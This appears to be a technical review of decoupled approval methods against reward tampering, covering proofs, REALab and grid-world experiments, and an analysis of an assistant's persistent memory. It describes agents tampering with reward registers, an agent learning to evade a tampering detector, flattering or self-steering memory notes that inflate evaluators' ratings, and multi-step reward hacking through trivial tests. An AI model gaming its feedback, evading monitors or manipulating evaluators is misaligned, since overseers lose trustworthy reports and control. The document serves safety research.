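$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{d}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$$

The first term on the right is the update without corruption, because $k$ comes from the same distribution as the action in the ordinary algorithm. We still need to show that the second term is zero.

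The offset $c_{s'}$ depends on the new state, which depends on the executed action $a$. The gradient depends on the query action $k$. For a given state and policy, the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, so the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\; \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$$

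This is the only step that uses independence. It also uses the assumption about corruption, since an offset that varied with $k$ couldn't be separated from the gradient. The last factor is zero for any policy:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

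The action probabilities add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. If every query gets the same bonus on average, the effects of the bonuses cancel out. Ordinary policy-gradient methods rely on this cancellation when they subtract a baseline from the feedback to reduce noise.

Example D9 shows the cancellation in numbers. Suppose a single parameter controls the probability of pressing the button through the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and the probability is currently one half. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 for a query about the button and −0.5 for a query about the task. Multiplying this gradient by the observed approval gives the push towards pressing the button. The four combinations of action and query are equally likely.

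| Executed action | Query action | Observed approval | Push towards pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Task | 1 | −0.5 |
| Task | Button | 0 | 0 |
| Button | Task | 11 | −5.5 |
| Button | Button | 10 | +5 |

The average push is −0.25, so training makes the button less likely. Without corruption, the pushes would be −0.5 for each query about the task and 0 for each query about the button, which also average −0.25. If the agent always queried the action it executed, only the first and last rows could occur, and the average would be +2.25, so training would make the button more likely.

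The last row also shows a limit of the result, because a single update pushes the agent strongly towards pressing when it happens to draw the button twice. Proposition 7 is about the average update, and with larger offsets it takes more ratings before the average outweighs the noise.

### Two kinds of incentive

Uesato and colleagues use the word "incentive" for the behaviour that a learning algorithm tends to produce, and define two kinds.

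Convergence incentives concern the policy that training ends with. An algorithm incentivises a policy if its policies converge to that policy with probability 1. Its convergence incentives are aligned if the final policy is approval-optimal.

Update incentives concern the direction of each step along the way. They are aligned if the expected update never lowers expected approval, in any state or at any time. Written out, the condition is

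$$\bar{R}(\bar{\theta}_{t+1}) \geq \bar{R}(\theta_t), \qquad \bar{R}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}[\delta(s, k)]$$

where $\bar{\theta}_{t+1}$ is the expected value of the new parameters. Both definitions use the true approval $\delta$, so an algorithm that raises only the observed approval doesn't satisfy them.

For DA-PG, Uesato and colleagues prove aligned update incentives for a simple kind of policy that mixes two fixed policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and learns only how much weight to give each. If $\sigma(z)$ is the weight on $\pi_1$, the expected gradient for $z$ is

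$$\sigma'(z)\,[\bar{R}(\pi_1) - \bar{R}(\pi_2)]$$

The slope $\sigma'(z)$ is always positive, so the weight shifts towards whichever policy has the higher true approval. In the worked example, $\pi_1$ always presses the button and $\pi_2$ always does the task. The slope is 0.25 and the difference in approval is −1, so their product is the −0.25 found above.

Proposition 7 alone doesn't guarantee convergence to the best policy, because DA-PG has the same expected updates as ordinary policy gradients and can get stuck at the same local maxima. DA-PG does converge to an approval-optimal policy when expected approval is a concave function of the policy's parameters, since a concave function has no local maxima below its global maximum. Expected approval generally isn't concave when the policy is a neural network.

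### Q-learning and the changing policy

Uesato and colleagues also adapt Q-learning. This algorithm keeps an estimate $Q(s, k)$ of the feedback for each action in each state, and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. The decoupled version, DA-QL, starts with every estimate at 0 and repeats these steps:

1. Observe the state $s$, and let $M(s)$ be the number of visits to it so far.
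2. Choose an action $a$ to carry out. This is the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability $1/M(s)$ the agent picks at random.
3. Choose a query action $k$ separately and in the same way, but never let the probability of a random pick fall below $\alpha_{\text{init}}|\mathcal{A}|$, where $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ is a small constant and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions.
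4. Carry out $a$, reach the new state $s'$ and receive $\tilde{d} = c(s', k, \delta(s, k))$.
5. Move the estimate for $k$ towards the observed approval:

$$Q(s,k) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\, Q(s,k) + \alpha\, \tilde{d}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\alpha_{\text{init}}}{M(s)\, \pi_K(k \mid s)}$$

$\pi_K(k \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent chose $k$ as its query. Dividing by it is an importance-sampling correction, which makes the step larger when the query was unlikely. The minimum amount of random querying keeps this probability high enough that the step size does not exceed 1.

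The correction matters even though the agent already draws $a$ and $k$ independently. When Uesato and colleagues ran Example D9 without it, the estimate for the button stayed above the estimate for the task on almost every step. The estimate for the task rose slowly until it overtook the estimate for the button, then dropped suddenly, and the cycle began again.

They explain this by confounding, where two things are correlated because they share a cause. The executed action and the query action are independent given the policy at that moment, but the policy changes during training and affects both. When the policy favours the button, the agent is more likely both to press it and to ask about it. Queries about the button therefore tend to coincide with high offsets without causing them.

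As an invented example, suppose training is split evenly between two phases. In the button phase, the agent chooses the button 95% of the time, for both execution and queries. In the task phase, it chooses the task 95% of the time for both. The average offset in the button phase is 9.5, so queries about the task return 10.5 on average and queries about the button return 9.5. In the task phase, the average offset is 0.5 and the queries return 1.5 and 0.5, so the task is ahead by 1 in both phases.

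But most queries about the task come from the task phase, where ratings are low, and most queries about the button come from the button phase, where ratings are high. The average rating is $0.05 \times 10.5 + 0.95 \times 1.5 = 1.95$ for the task and $0.95 \times 9.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 9.05$ for the button. An agent that weights every rating equally will conclude that the button is far better.

The correction gives more weight to the rare queries in each phase, so that both phases count equally for both actions. The averages become 6 for the task and 5 for the button, which restores the true difference of 1. DA-PG needs no separate correction because the gradient of a log-probability already divides by the probability.

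### Guarantees for Q-learning

With the correction, the expected step size for an action is its probability of being the query times a step that is inversely proportional to that probability. The result is $\alpha_{\text{init}}/M(s)$ for every action. Proposition 9 uses this to show that the expected change in an estimate has the form

$$h_1\,(\delta(s,k) - Q_t(s,k)) + h_2$$

where $h_1$ is positive and neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ depends on the query. The corruption appears only in $h_2$, which cancels when one compares two actions. If the evaluator prefers $k_1$ to $k_2$ but the estimates put them level or in the wrong order, the expected update raises $k_1$ relative to $k_2$. This plays the part that aligned update incentives play for policy gradients.

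Proposition 10 concerns the end of training. With probability 1,

$$(Q_t(s,k) - Q_t(s,k')) - (\delta(s,k) - \delta(s,k')) \to 0$$

The differences between estimates converge to the differences in true approval. The estimates may all be too high by the same amount, but their order is right, so an agent that picks the highest one becomes approval-optimal.

The proof follows the standard convergence proof for Q-learning. It tracks the error in the difference between two estimates and shows that corruption adds nothing to that error on average. The step sizes shrink slowly enough for the agent to overcome any bad starting estimate, but quickly enough for the remaining noise to die out. The agent must keep returning to every state for the proof to hold, because the estimates for a state stop changing once the agent stops visiting it.

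Uesato and colleagues then ran each algorithm 100 times on Example D9, drawing the starting estimates from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent favoured the task more than 80% of the time.

| Algorithm | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| DA-QL with the correction | 98% |
| DA-QL without the correction | 15% |
| Q-learning that rates the executed action | 0% |
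| DA-PG | 95% |
| Policy gradients that rate the executed action | 0% |

Even in the other 2% of DA-QL runs, the agent favoured the task more than half the time. DA-PG's failures came from starting points so unfavourable that the agent never explored enough to learn. The proof about the expected update didn't help in those runs because the agent almost never submitted the better action as a query.

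The 15% also depends on the starting point. When the initial estimates made pressing the button unlikely, uncorrected DA-QL often learned to do the task, because few queries coincided with a press. Partial decoupling could therefore be useful where other safeguards make tampering rare at the start of training. The version that rates executed actions doesn't have this advantage, because every press brings a high rating for pressing.

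The corrected and uncorrected versions of DA-QL can learn opposite behaviour even though they receive feedback from the same function. Uesato and colleagues therefore analyse the learning algorithm step by step instead of assuming that the agent maximises whatever its feedback measures. They also test both algorithms with neural networks in a simulated 3D world.

### What the proofs assume

All of these results assume accurate approval, which decoupling can make harder to give. Evaluators can often see what happened after an executed action, but they usually have to imagine what would follow a query action. The theory also doesn't solve the problem of proposals that are persuasive in themselves, which Christiano's procedure already had. If the evaluator rates a bad action highly because its description is attractive, decoupled approval will reinforce that action just as it would a good one.

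The analysis is also tabular, meaning it treats each state separately. Proposition 7 holds for any policy with adjustable parameters, but only for the expected update in one state at a time. In a neural network, an update in one state changes behaviour in others. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent could learn to tamper through this generalisation, even if checks prevent tampering during training.

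The third assumption is additive query-independent corruption, which Uesato and colleagues acknowledge is too strong for many real settings. It fails for self-aggrandising actions, which raise the observed ratings of queries about themselves. For example, an agent might send the evaluator a message arguing that such messages are valuable. An evaluator who believes it will give a higher rating to the next proposal to send such a message, but not to a proposal to do the task. A saved note could have the same effect.

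Suppose we change Example D9 so that pressing the button adds 10 to the rating of queries about the button and nothing to the rating of queries about the task. If the agent presses the button with probability $p$, queries about the button return $10p$ on average, and queries about the task return 1. The expected update therefore favours the task when $p$ is below 0.1 and the button when $p$ is above 0.1. An agent that starts at 5% will tend to stop pressing the button, while one that starts at 20% will tend to press it more often. If the evaluator rated executed actions instead, pressing the button would get a rating of 10 and doing the task would get 1, no matter how rarely the agent pressed the button.

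This fits a conjecture by Uesato and colleagues that the update incentives could remain aligned with high probability under much weaker assumptions, provided the agent is unlikely enough to choose a self-aggrandising action at each step. They haven't proved it, and the modified example suggests that the larger the action's effect, the less likely it must be. If pressing the button added 100 instead of 10, the threshold would fall from 10% to 1%.

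## What happened when decoupled approval was tested?

The proofs treat each state separately and assume that corruption shifts every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues tested the method with neural networks by training agents in REALab, a platform of simulated 3D worlds that Kumar and colleagues built to study tampering.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

In REALab, the reward passes through the simulated world, where the agent can change it, whereas most simulated environments send it straight to the learning algorithm. A register stores a number as the distance between a base block and an offset block. At each step, the feedback function writes its number to the register, and the agent learns from the number the register then shows. If the agent pushes or throws either block, the number changes. Moving the offset block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the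 base block corrupts all later ones.

In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent controls an avatar, sees from its viewpoint, and has a fixed time to collect apples. Small apples worth 1 each lie around a large room. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which unlocks when the avatar stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first, then open the door. The agent's score, or return, is the total true reward from the apples, regardless of what the register shows.

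Uesato and colleagues measured tampering by comparing the number written to the register with the number the agent read from it. If nobody disturbs the blocks, the two numbers differ only by small errors in the physics simulation. An episode counted as tampering if the numbers differed by more than 10 at any point. This measure does not account for intention, so an avatar that stumbles into a block on its way to an apple can count the same as one that throws the block to get a high rating.

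One agent therefore served as a baseline. It learned from secure rewards that bypassed the registers, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks, but 6% of its episodes still counted as tampering. These were presumably accidents, so about 6% is the lowest rate one can reasonably expect from an agent that neither seeks nor avoids the blocks.

### The evaluator and the agents

No person rated any actions. Uesato and colleagues took the neural network of the agent with secure rewards, which estimates how much total reward will follow each action, and used it as the evaluator. The approval of a query action $k$ was

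$$\delta(s,k) = Q(s,k) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{k'} Q(s,k')$$

where $Q(s,k)$ is the network's estimate and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The rating is positive if the action is better than the average of all available actions. The evaluator made no effort to mark down tampering.

Uesato and colleagues trained coupled and decoupled approval agents, all using myopic optimisation, and built each version with Q-learning and with policy gradients. The evaluator rated the action that a coupled agent carried out, whereas for a decoupled agent it rated a separately drawn query action. They also trained a standard reinforcement learning agent, which used Q-learning on ordinary rewards read from the register and gave actions credit for later rewards. Another agent was identical to this one except that a tampering detector could penalise it.

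| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent tampered in most episodes and collected almost no apples. Its return was 1.0, equivalent to collecting one small apple.

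### What myopia achieved and what decoupling added

Most of the reduction in tampering came from learning myopically from approval, before decoupling was added. Among the Q-learning agents, this change cut tampering from 78% to 26%, even though the evaluator was still rating executed actions. The videos suggest that tampering fell because a myopic agent gets no credit for walking to a register. Standard training credits the walk with the high feedback that follows, so a standard agent can learn to cross the room to reach one. Uesato and colleagues observed that their coupled agent tampered only when its normal route to the apples brought it close to a register. It would then throw or carry a block for a high rating and go back to collecting apples.

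However, this comparison changes two things at once. The coupled agent was myopic, and it learned from an evaluator that had trained on secure rewards and knew how to do the task. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed. The comparison is even looser for policy gradients, because there was no standard policy-gradient agent.

The effect of decoupling is easier to isolate, since the coupled and decoupled versions differ only in which action the evaluator rates, except that the decoupled Q-learning agent also has the importance-sampling correction that the theory requires. With policy gradients, decoupling cut tampering by 12 percentage points, to the level of the agent with secure rewards. With Q-learning, it cut tampering by 14 points, but to twice that level. When Uesato and colleagues removed the correction, the Q-learning agent tampered in 19% of episodes and had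 a return of 10.2, so drawing the rated action separately and applying the correction each accounted for about half of the 14 points. They suggest that the correction may work less well with neural networks than in the tabular case, but they don't rule out other explanations.

Decoupling raised the Q-learning agent's return by 2.4. The policy-gradient agent's return rose by only 0.3, which is too little to distinguish from chance because returns could vary by almost 1 between training runs.

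The benefit of decoupling depends on where the agent can tamper. If every register had stood far from the apples, myopic optimisation might have been enough. Kumar and colleagues had to tune the placement of the registers, so the coupled agents' rates of 18% and 26% aren't necessarily typical. Uesato and colleagues expect real approval-trained agents to choose among larger actions, such as instructions to another program, because people find these easier to rate than small movements. A single action of this size, such as saving a note, could then tamper with the feedback as part of an otherwise good plan, and myopic optimisation would not discourage it.

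### A detector that the agent learned to evade

Uesato and colleagues also tried the obvious alternative of penalising tampering. They trained a neural network to detect it, using labelled examples from standard agents that tampered and from agents with secure rewards. They reduced the reward in proportion to the network's estimate of the probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that estimate rose above 0.5.

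Before anyone trained an agent against the detector, it caught every episode in which a standard agent tampered, though that agent had not contributed to the detector's training data. When Uesato and colleagues added the detector to the agent with secure rewards, it ended none of that agent's episodes early, and tampering fell from 6% to 2%.

But the agent that learned from the registers eventually found a way of moving the blocks that was unlike the detector's training examples, though this took longer to learn than ordinary tampering. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector's cut-off. Alarms would become rarer as the agent got better at avoiding them, and a developer who looked only at the detector's output could mistake that for success.

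Unlike decoupled approval, the penalty leaves the high feedback for tampering in place, so training pushes the agent toward any tampering the detector misses. Uesato and colleagues still consider detectors useful alongside decoupling, because a penalty can actively discourage tampering. They also suggest using a detector to decide whether to release an agent.

### A displaced block as a lasting error

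Moving the base block is the closest thing in these tests to saving a note, because a single move, perhaps accidental, makes every later reading in the episode wrong.

Such an error can greatly reduce the return of agents that learn by imitation. Their feedback was the action that a skilled demonstrator would take, written to the register as a whole number. They had a return of 14.0 with secure feedback. With feedback from the registers, one version got about half that and the other about a quarter. Uesato and colleagues attribute this mainly to random movements that shifted the readings for a whole episode. If the demonstrator chooses action 3 and a displaced block adds 1 to the reading, the agent learns to copy action 4.

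The approval agents coped with the same shifts, which only made learning noisier. This suggests they might also cope with a note of general praise, but it is weak evidence about a note that favours one kind of proposal. In REALab, lasting corruption is always a constant shift, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is never tied to particular actions. The evaluator is also a fixed network whose standards the agent can't change. A persuasive note would alter the evaluator's judgement, whereas a displaced block alters the number that reaches the agent.

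Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that REALab doesn't fully satisfy the assumption of additive query-independent corruption. The query action also passes through a register, so in principle a displaced block could change which action the evaluator rates. The good result for policy gradients therefore goes somewhat beyond what the proofs cover, but the experiments don't measure how badly the assumption can be violated before the method fails.

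### Seek-Avoid and random environments

Uesato and colleagues ran most of the agents on a second 3D task, Seek-Avoid, in which the avatar collects some objects and avoids others. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes and had a return of 1.6. All the approval agents tampered in 1 to 3% of episodes, including 3% for the corrected decoupled Q-learning agent and 1% for the coupled agents.

These results are not evidence for decoupling, because the evaluator was different. Uesato and colleagues had trained it to avoid tampering, using direct access to both the true and the observed reward, so it had already learned to give low ratings to tampering with the blocks. On Seek-Avoid, when they used an evaluator without this training, the network that supplied the ratings tampered often when it chose the actions itself, and so did the agents trained on its ratings.

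The clearest evidence for decoupling comes from much simpler environments. Uesato and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 small decision processes, each with ten states and four actions, and made the corruption larger than the rewards. For each one, they trained an agent without corruption to act as the evaluator, then trained a coupled and a decoupled policy-gradient agent on its ratings. They counted an agent as successful if its true return was more than 80% of the evaluator's.

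The decoupled agent succeeded in all 1,000 environments and the coupled agent in 35% of them. On average, the coupled agent had higher observed approval and lower true approval, as the theory predicts. Both agents were myopic and had the same evaluator, so myopia can't explain the gap. But these environments are close to those covered by the proofs, so the experiment mostly confirms that the algorithm behaves as proved.

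### How far the results reach

The 3D results are averages over two training runs per agent, each tested on 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3% between runs, except for the standard agents, which varied by 20% across three runs. The gap between coupled and decoupled agents on Unlock Door is therefore probably real, but the standard agent's exact figure of 78% is much less certain.

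The approval agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, although many stopped improving much earlier. A person rating one action per second without a break would need more than three years to rate that many. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods that learned an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

The simulated evaluator may also have overestimated the agent. It rated each action roughly as if the agent would act as well as possible afterwards, so an action that opened up a difficult but valuable route got a high rating even if the agent wasn't skilled enough to follow it. Ideally, approval would reflect what the agent is likely to do next, but then the evaluator would have to revise its ratings as the agent improved.

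A short literature search found no independent replication of these experiments since 2020, and no test of decoupled approval on a language model. Kumar and colleagues built REALab on an internal DeepMind simulator, which makes exact replication difficult for anyone outside the company.

The nearest follow-up tested myopic approval without decoupling. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to a small grid world from Farquhar and colleagues, in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice. Heath confirmed from the original team's released data, without repeating the full training, that the ordinary agent exploited this in 91.5% of cases and the myopic one in none. In Heath's own short runs, a learned model replaced the exact approval signal. The best of these agents never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time,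 compared with 99.9% under exact approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents. An agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat yet, so it remains unclear from these runs how well approval training works with an imperfect evaluator.

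## Does the guarantee hold when the agent writes to persistent memory?

The guarantee holds for only some saved notes. Decoupled approval still ranks proposals correctly when a note raises every rating by the same amount, but it can rank them wrongly when a note raises the ratings of similar notes and stays in memory. These conclusions are derived from published definitions, using invented numbers, and nobody appears to have tested them.

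### The store as part of the state

The corruption function depends on the state of the world, and a saved note can be part of that state. Reinforcement learning researchers have long treated memory this way. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave an agent actions that set and clear bits in an external memory, and included those bits in its input. In one of their problems, a cart drives between a loading point and an unloading point but can't see whether it is loaded. It can use one bit of memory to record this.

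Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The Act of Remembering*, define an external memory as

$$\langle M, W, \Gamma, \eta \rangle$$

Here $M$ is the set of possible memory contents and $W$ is the set of writing actions. $\Gamma$ gives the probability distribution over the memory's new contents after a write, and $\eta$ gives the distribution over its initial contents. The agent sees the memory at every step, along with its ordinary observation.

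For an assistant that saves notes, the state is therefore a pair $s = (x, m)$, where $x$ is the task situation and $m$ is what the store contains. A memory write changes $m$ to $m'$. If the agent submits a proposed write $k$ for rating, the observed approval is

$$\tilde{d} = c\big((x', m'),\, k,\, \delta((x, m), k)\big)$$

A note can therefore corrupt the rating in the session that saves it, and in later sessions too.

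Toro Icarte and colleagues draw the memory afresh from $\eta$ at the start of every episode, and only the agent reads it. An assistant's persistent memory instead carries over from one session to the next, and an evaluator may read it too.

True approval can legitimately depend on what is already in the store, because a second copy of an accurate note is worth less than the first. The store's influence counts as corruption only when it distorts the evaluator's judgement. In practice, it may be hard to separate information from persuasion.

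The proof for decoupled policy gradients covers each state separately, so it applies to every combination of task and memory store. The agent doesn't need to see the whole store, because the shared offset cancels whether or not it does.

The convergence proof for decoupled Q-learning doesn't carry over as easily, because it requires the agent to keep returning to every state. A memory store that only grows never returns to its earlier contents. If the agent can overwrite the store, it could restore them in principle, but a 25-kilobyte file has $2^{200{,}000}$ possible contents, too many to revisit in practice.

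### A note that raises every rating

Suppose the invoicing assistant writes either an accurate note, with a true approval of 1, or a flattering note, with a true approval of 0. It writes the flattering note with probability $p$. The flattering note contains general praise, and an evaluator who finds it in the store adds 10 to every rating.

If the store starts empty, this is the button example that Uesato and colleagues analysed. With coupled approval, the accurate note is rated 1 and the flattering note 10. With decoupled approval, their average ratings are $1 + 10p$ and $10p$ respectively, so the accurate note's average is higher by 1.

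The flattering note is still there in the next session. If a second flattering note adds nothing further, every rating in that session is 10 too high whatever the agent writes, so even coupled ratings correctly put the accurate note ahead, 11 to 10. Coupled training then rewards only the first flattering note in each store, but that is enough to teach the agent to write one whenever it finds the store empty. If each new flattering note adds another 10, coupled training rewards every one. Decoupled training keeps the accurate note ahead by 1 in both cases.

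The offset does slow learning. For the earlier one-parameter policy with $p = 1/2$, the push towards the flattering note has a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25 without corruption. With general praise already in the store, the push is −5.5 after a query about the accurate note and +5 after a query about the flattering one. The mean is still −0.25, but the standard deviation is 5.25, which is 21 times as large. Training would therefore need $21^2 = 441$ times as many ratings to estimate the mean equally well.

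Much of this noise is avoidable, because a lasting offset is easy to predict. Training can subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical rating in the current state. With a baseline of 10.5 in the store that contains the praise, both pushes become −0.25 and the noise disappears. But the baseline has to depend on the store. If half of the stores contain the praise and training uses a single baseline of 5.5, about half of the noise remains in the stores with the praise, and the clean stores become noisier than with no baseline.

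Adding 10 to every rating also assumes a scale with no maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, if the praise adds 0.5 to two proposals that would otherwise get 0.6 and 0.4, the better one is capped at 1 and the other gets 0.9, so the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. If the praise adds 0.6 or more, both proposals get 1, and decoupling can't recover which is better. The same problem arises at the bottom of the scale if a note lowers ratings. This is a realistic possibility because Liang and colleagues found that notes from harmless sessions, which no training had rewarded, shifted later judgements in both directions.

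### A note that raises the ratings of similar notes

Now suppose the flattering note reads: "Summaries that stress the assistant's reliability have proved the most useful." An evaluator who finds it in the store adds 10 only to the ratings of proposed notes that stress the assistant's reliability. If the store starts empty, the decoupled ratings average 1 for the accurate note and $10p$ for the flattering one. As with the self-aggrandising button, the accurate note is rated higher on average as long as $p$ is below 0.1.

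Uesato and colleagues hoped that self-aggrandising actions would do no harm if the agent was unlikely enough to choose one at each step. That hope is less plausible for notes, because they last. If the agent writes a flattering note with the same probability $p$ each time and nobody removes any notes, the chance that the store contains at least one after the $n$th write is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The average rating of a flattering query is 10 times this chance. For $p = 0.01$, it is 0.1 at the first write, well below the accurate note's 1. It reaches 0.96 at the tenth write and 1.05 at the eleventh, where it first exceeds the accurate note's rating. By the hundredth write it is 6.3.

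| Chance of a flattering note at each write | First write at which the flattering note rates higher on average |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3rd |
| 1% | 11th |
| 0.1% | 106th |
| 0.01% | 1,054th |

Making the flattering note ten times rarer delays the reversal about tenfold but doesn't prevent it.

These figures are averages over many copies of the agent, each with its own store. In any single store, the change is abrupt. Before a flattering note enters the store, decoupled training favours the accurate note, provided $p$ is below 0.1. Afterwards, the evaluator gives 10 to flattering proposals and 1 to accurate ones, whether or not the agent executes them, so decoupling makes no difference. An agent that reads its store could learn to write accurate notes in clean stores and flattering notes in contaminated ones. A developer who tested only new installations would then see only accurate notes.

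The table uses a constant $p$, but training lowers $p$ while the accurate note is ahead. The chance that a flattering note has entered the store can't exceed the sum of the chances at each write. If $p$ starts at 4% and halves after every write, that sum never exceeds 8%, so the accurate note stays ahead indefinitely.

Policy-gradient training doesn't lower $p$ that fast. For the single-parameter policy with a fixed step size, the push towards the accurate note weakens as $p$ falls, because the agent rarely queries the flattering note. In the long run, $p$ falls no faster than in proportion to $1/n$. The sum $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots$ grows without limit, so on average the order eventually flips, though this could take a very long time. To be safe, the total probability over all writes has to stay low, which is stricter than requiring a low probability at each step.

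Resetting the store makes the requirement much easier to meet. If a developer restores a clean store after every five writes and $p$ is 0.01, the chance that the store contains a flattering note never exceeds 4.9%, so the average rating of a flattering query never exceeds 0.49. As a rough rule for this example, the developer has to reset the store within $0.1/p$ writes. A stronger note would require more frequent resets. But a reset also removes accurate notes, unless someone reviews them and puts them back.

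Proposals that can sway the evaluator just by being read are also a bigger problem with notes than with buttons, because the evaluator has to read a note to judge it. If reading the flattering note adds 2 to its own rating, it gets 2 and the accurate note gets 1, however rarely the agent writes the flattering one. A human evaluator may also remember the flattery when rating the next proposal. In that case, the query has changed the state of the world, which the theory assumes only executed actions can do.

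### A note that steers the agent's later work

A note can affect feedback even if the evaluator never reads the store. Suppose only the agent reads the store, and it can save the instruction "End every report with a confident confirmation" instead of the flattering note. The evaluator still gives the accurate note 1 and the instruction 0. But in the next session, the confirmation misleads the evaluator into giving the agent's report 3 instead of 1.

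If training also credits the write with the next session's rating, the accurate note earns $1 + \gamma$ and the instruction earns $3\gamma$, so the instruction earns more when $\gamma$ is above 0.5. The table compares the two notes for $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, with the accurate note first.

| Credit for the write | Evaluator rates the executed write | Evaluator rates a separate query |
|---|---|---|
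| Own rating only ($\gamma = 0$) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Own rating plus the next session's ($\gamma = 0.9$) | 1.9 and 2.7 | 1.9 and 2.7 |

The columns are identical, so myopic optimisation removes the credit for the instruction and decoupling makes no difference. In the bottom right cell, training uses the query to learn about the write's own rating but credits the next session's rating to the executed write, because that write caused it. Crediting the later rating to the query would only add noise, because the query never entered the store.

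Farquhar and colleagues tested something similar with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that its later code could easily pass. It earned high rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The myopic model earned lower rewards but did better on those tests. The test cases were like a saved note in that the model wrote them in one step and used them in the next, although they lasted only two steps.

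Myopic optimisation works only if later results don't affect the rating of the write. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking can return when approval depends on outcomes. This is a problem for memory because the natural way to judge a note is to wait and see whether it helps. If the evaluator rates the instruction highly after seeing an impressive report in the next session, that rating restores the incentive for multi-step reward hacking even though $\gamma$ is 0. The same happens if a developer grades a whole project after ten sessions and gives every memory write that grade.

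Credit for later rewards can also lead an agent to mislead itself. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe an agent that must press a button to switch off a downward force before it can easily reach a cookie. It can't see whether the force is on, so it records this in one bit of memory. If it records too early that the force is off, it wrongly believes it can go straight to the cookie. Q-learning normally values an action partly by how promising the next state looks, so the false record can get credit for progress the agent hasn't made. Neither of the two standard algorithms they tried learned to use the one-bit memory consistently. A myopic assistant would get no such credit for a false note that the export works.

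Setting $\gamma$ to 0 doesn't guarantee that a learner behaves myopically. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested learners on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each learner plays against its own past self. Defecting earns a higher reward in the current round, but cooperating raises the reward in the next one. A myopic learner should always defect, but Q-learning sometimes failed this test. Population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best fifth, could also make learners fail it.

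A developer could make the same mistake with notes by training several copies of an assistant myopically and keeping the one with the best ratings over a month. This selection would favour a copy whose notes steer its later work towards high ratings, even if no single update rewarded those notes.

Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that a learner would not benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in their simple tests, but not in a simulated content recommendation system. The equivalent for assistants would be to swap their memory stores. The mixed results are a reason to test that before relying on it.

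### Why one clean rating can be enough

Myopic optimisation doesn't correct a rating that a note has already distorted. To correct it, the learner needs either one observation from a state known to be safe or observations from more than twice as many states as could be corrupt, according to Everitt and colleagues' theorem on decoupled feedback. Their theorem is about the rewards of states, but the same reasoning applies if we treat each session's store as a different state from which to rate the same proposal.

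Suppose an assistant runs for ten sessions and saves the note about reliable summaries after session 3. The note is in the store from session 4 to session 10, so it corrupts seven sessions. A guaranteed majority would then need at least 15 sessions, not ten. If the evaluator rated the same flattering proposal once in each session, the three correct ratings would be outvoted by seven false ones. The false ratings would also agree, because they would all come from the same note.

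Running the assistant for longer doesn't help. If the note enters the store after session $m$, the false ratings match the correct ones in number at session $2m$ and outnumber them from then on. Over ten sessions, the correct ratings keep their majority only if the note enters after session 6 or later.

One rating is enough if the evaluator gives it with a clean store. In the example, that rating would be 1 for the accurate note and 0 for the flattering one, no matter how many contaminated sessions came before. The designers also have to know that the store is clean. Sessions 1 to 3 were clean, but the designers can't tell which ratings to trust unless they know when the note appeared. Finally, the rating has to be about the current proposal, so ratings of other proposals from the first session aren't enough.

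A clean store can contain notes, as long as they don't distort the evaluator's judgement. For example, the evaluator may need to know that the export still fails on credit notes to judge a proposed note about it. Someone therefore has to decide which notes would distort the evaluator's judgement. Cleaning the store also doesn't remove bias the evaluator already has. A human evaluator may remember last week's praise, and a model evaluator trained on contaminated ratings may have learned to favour flattering notes.

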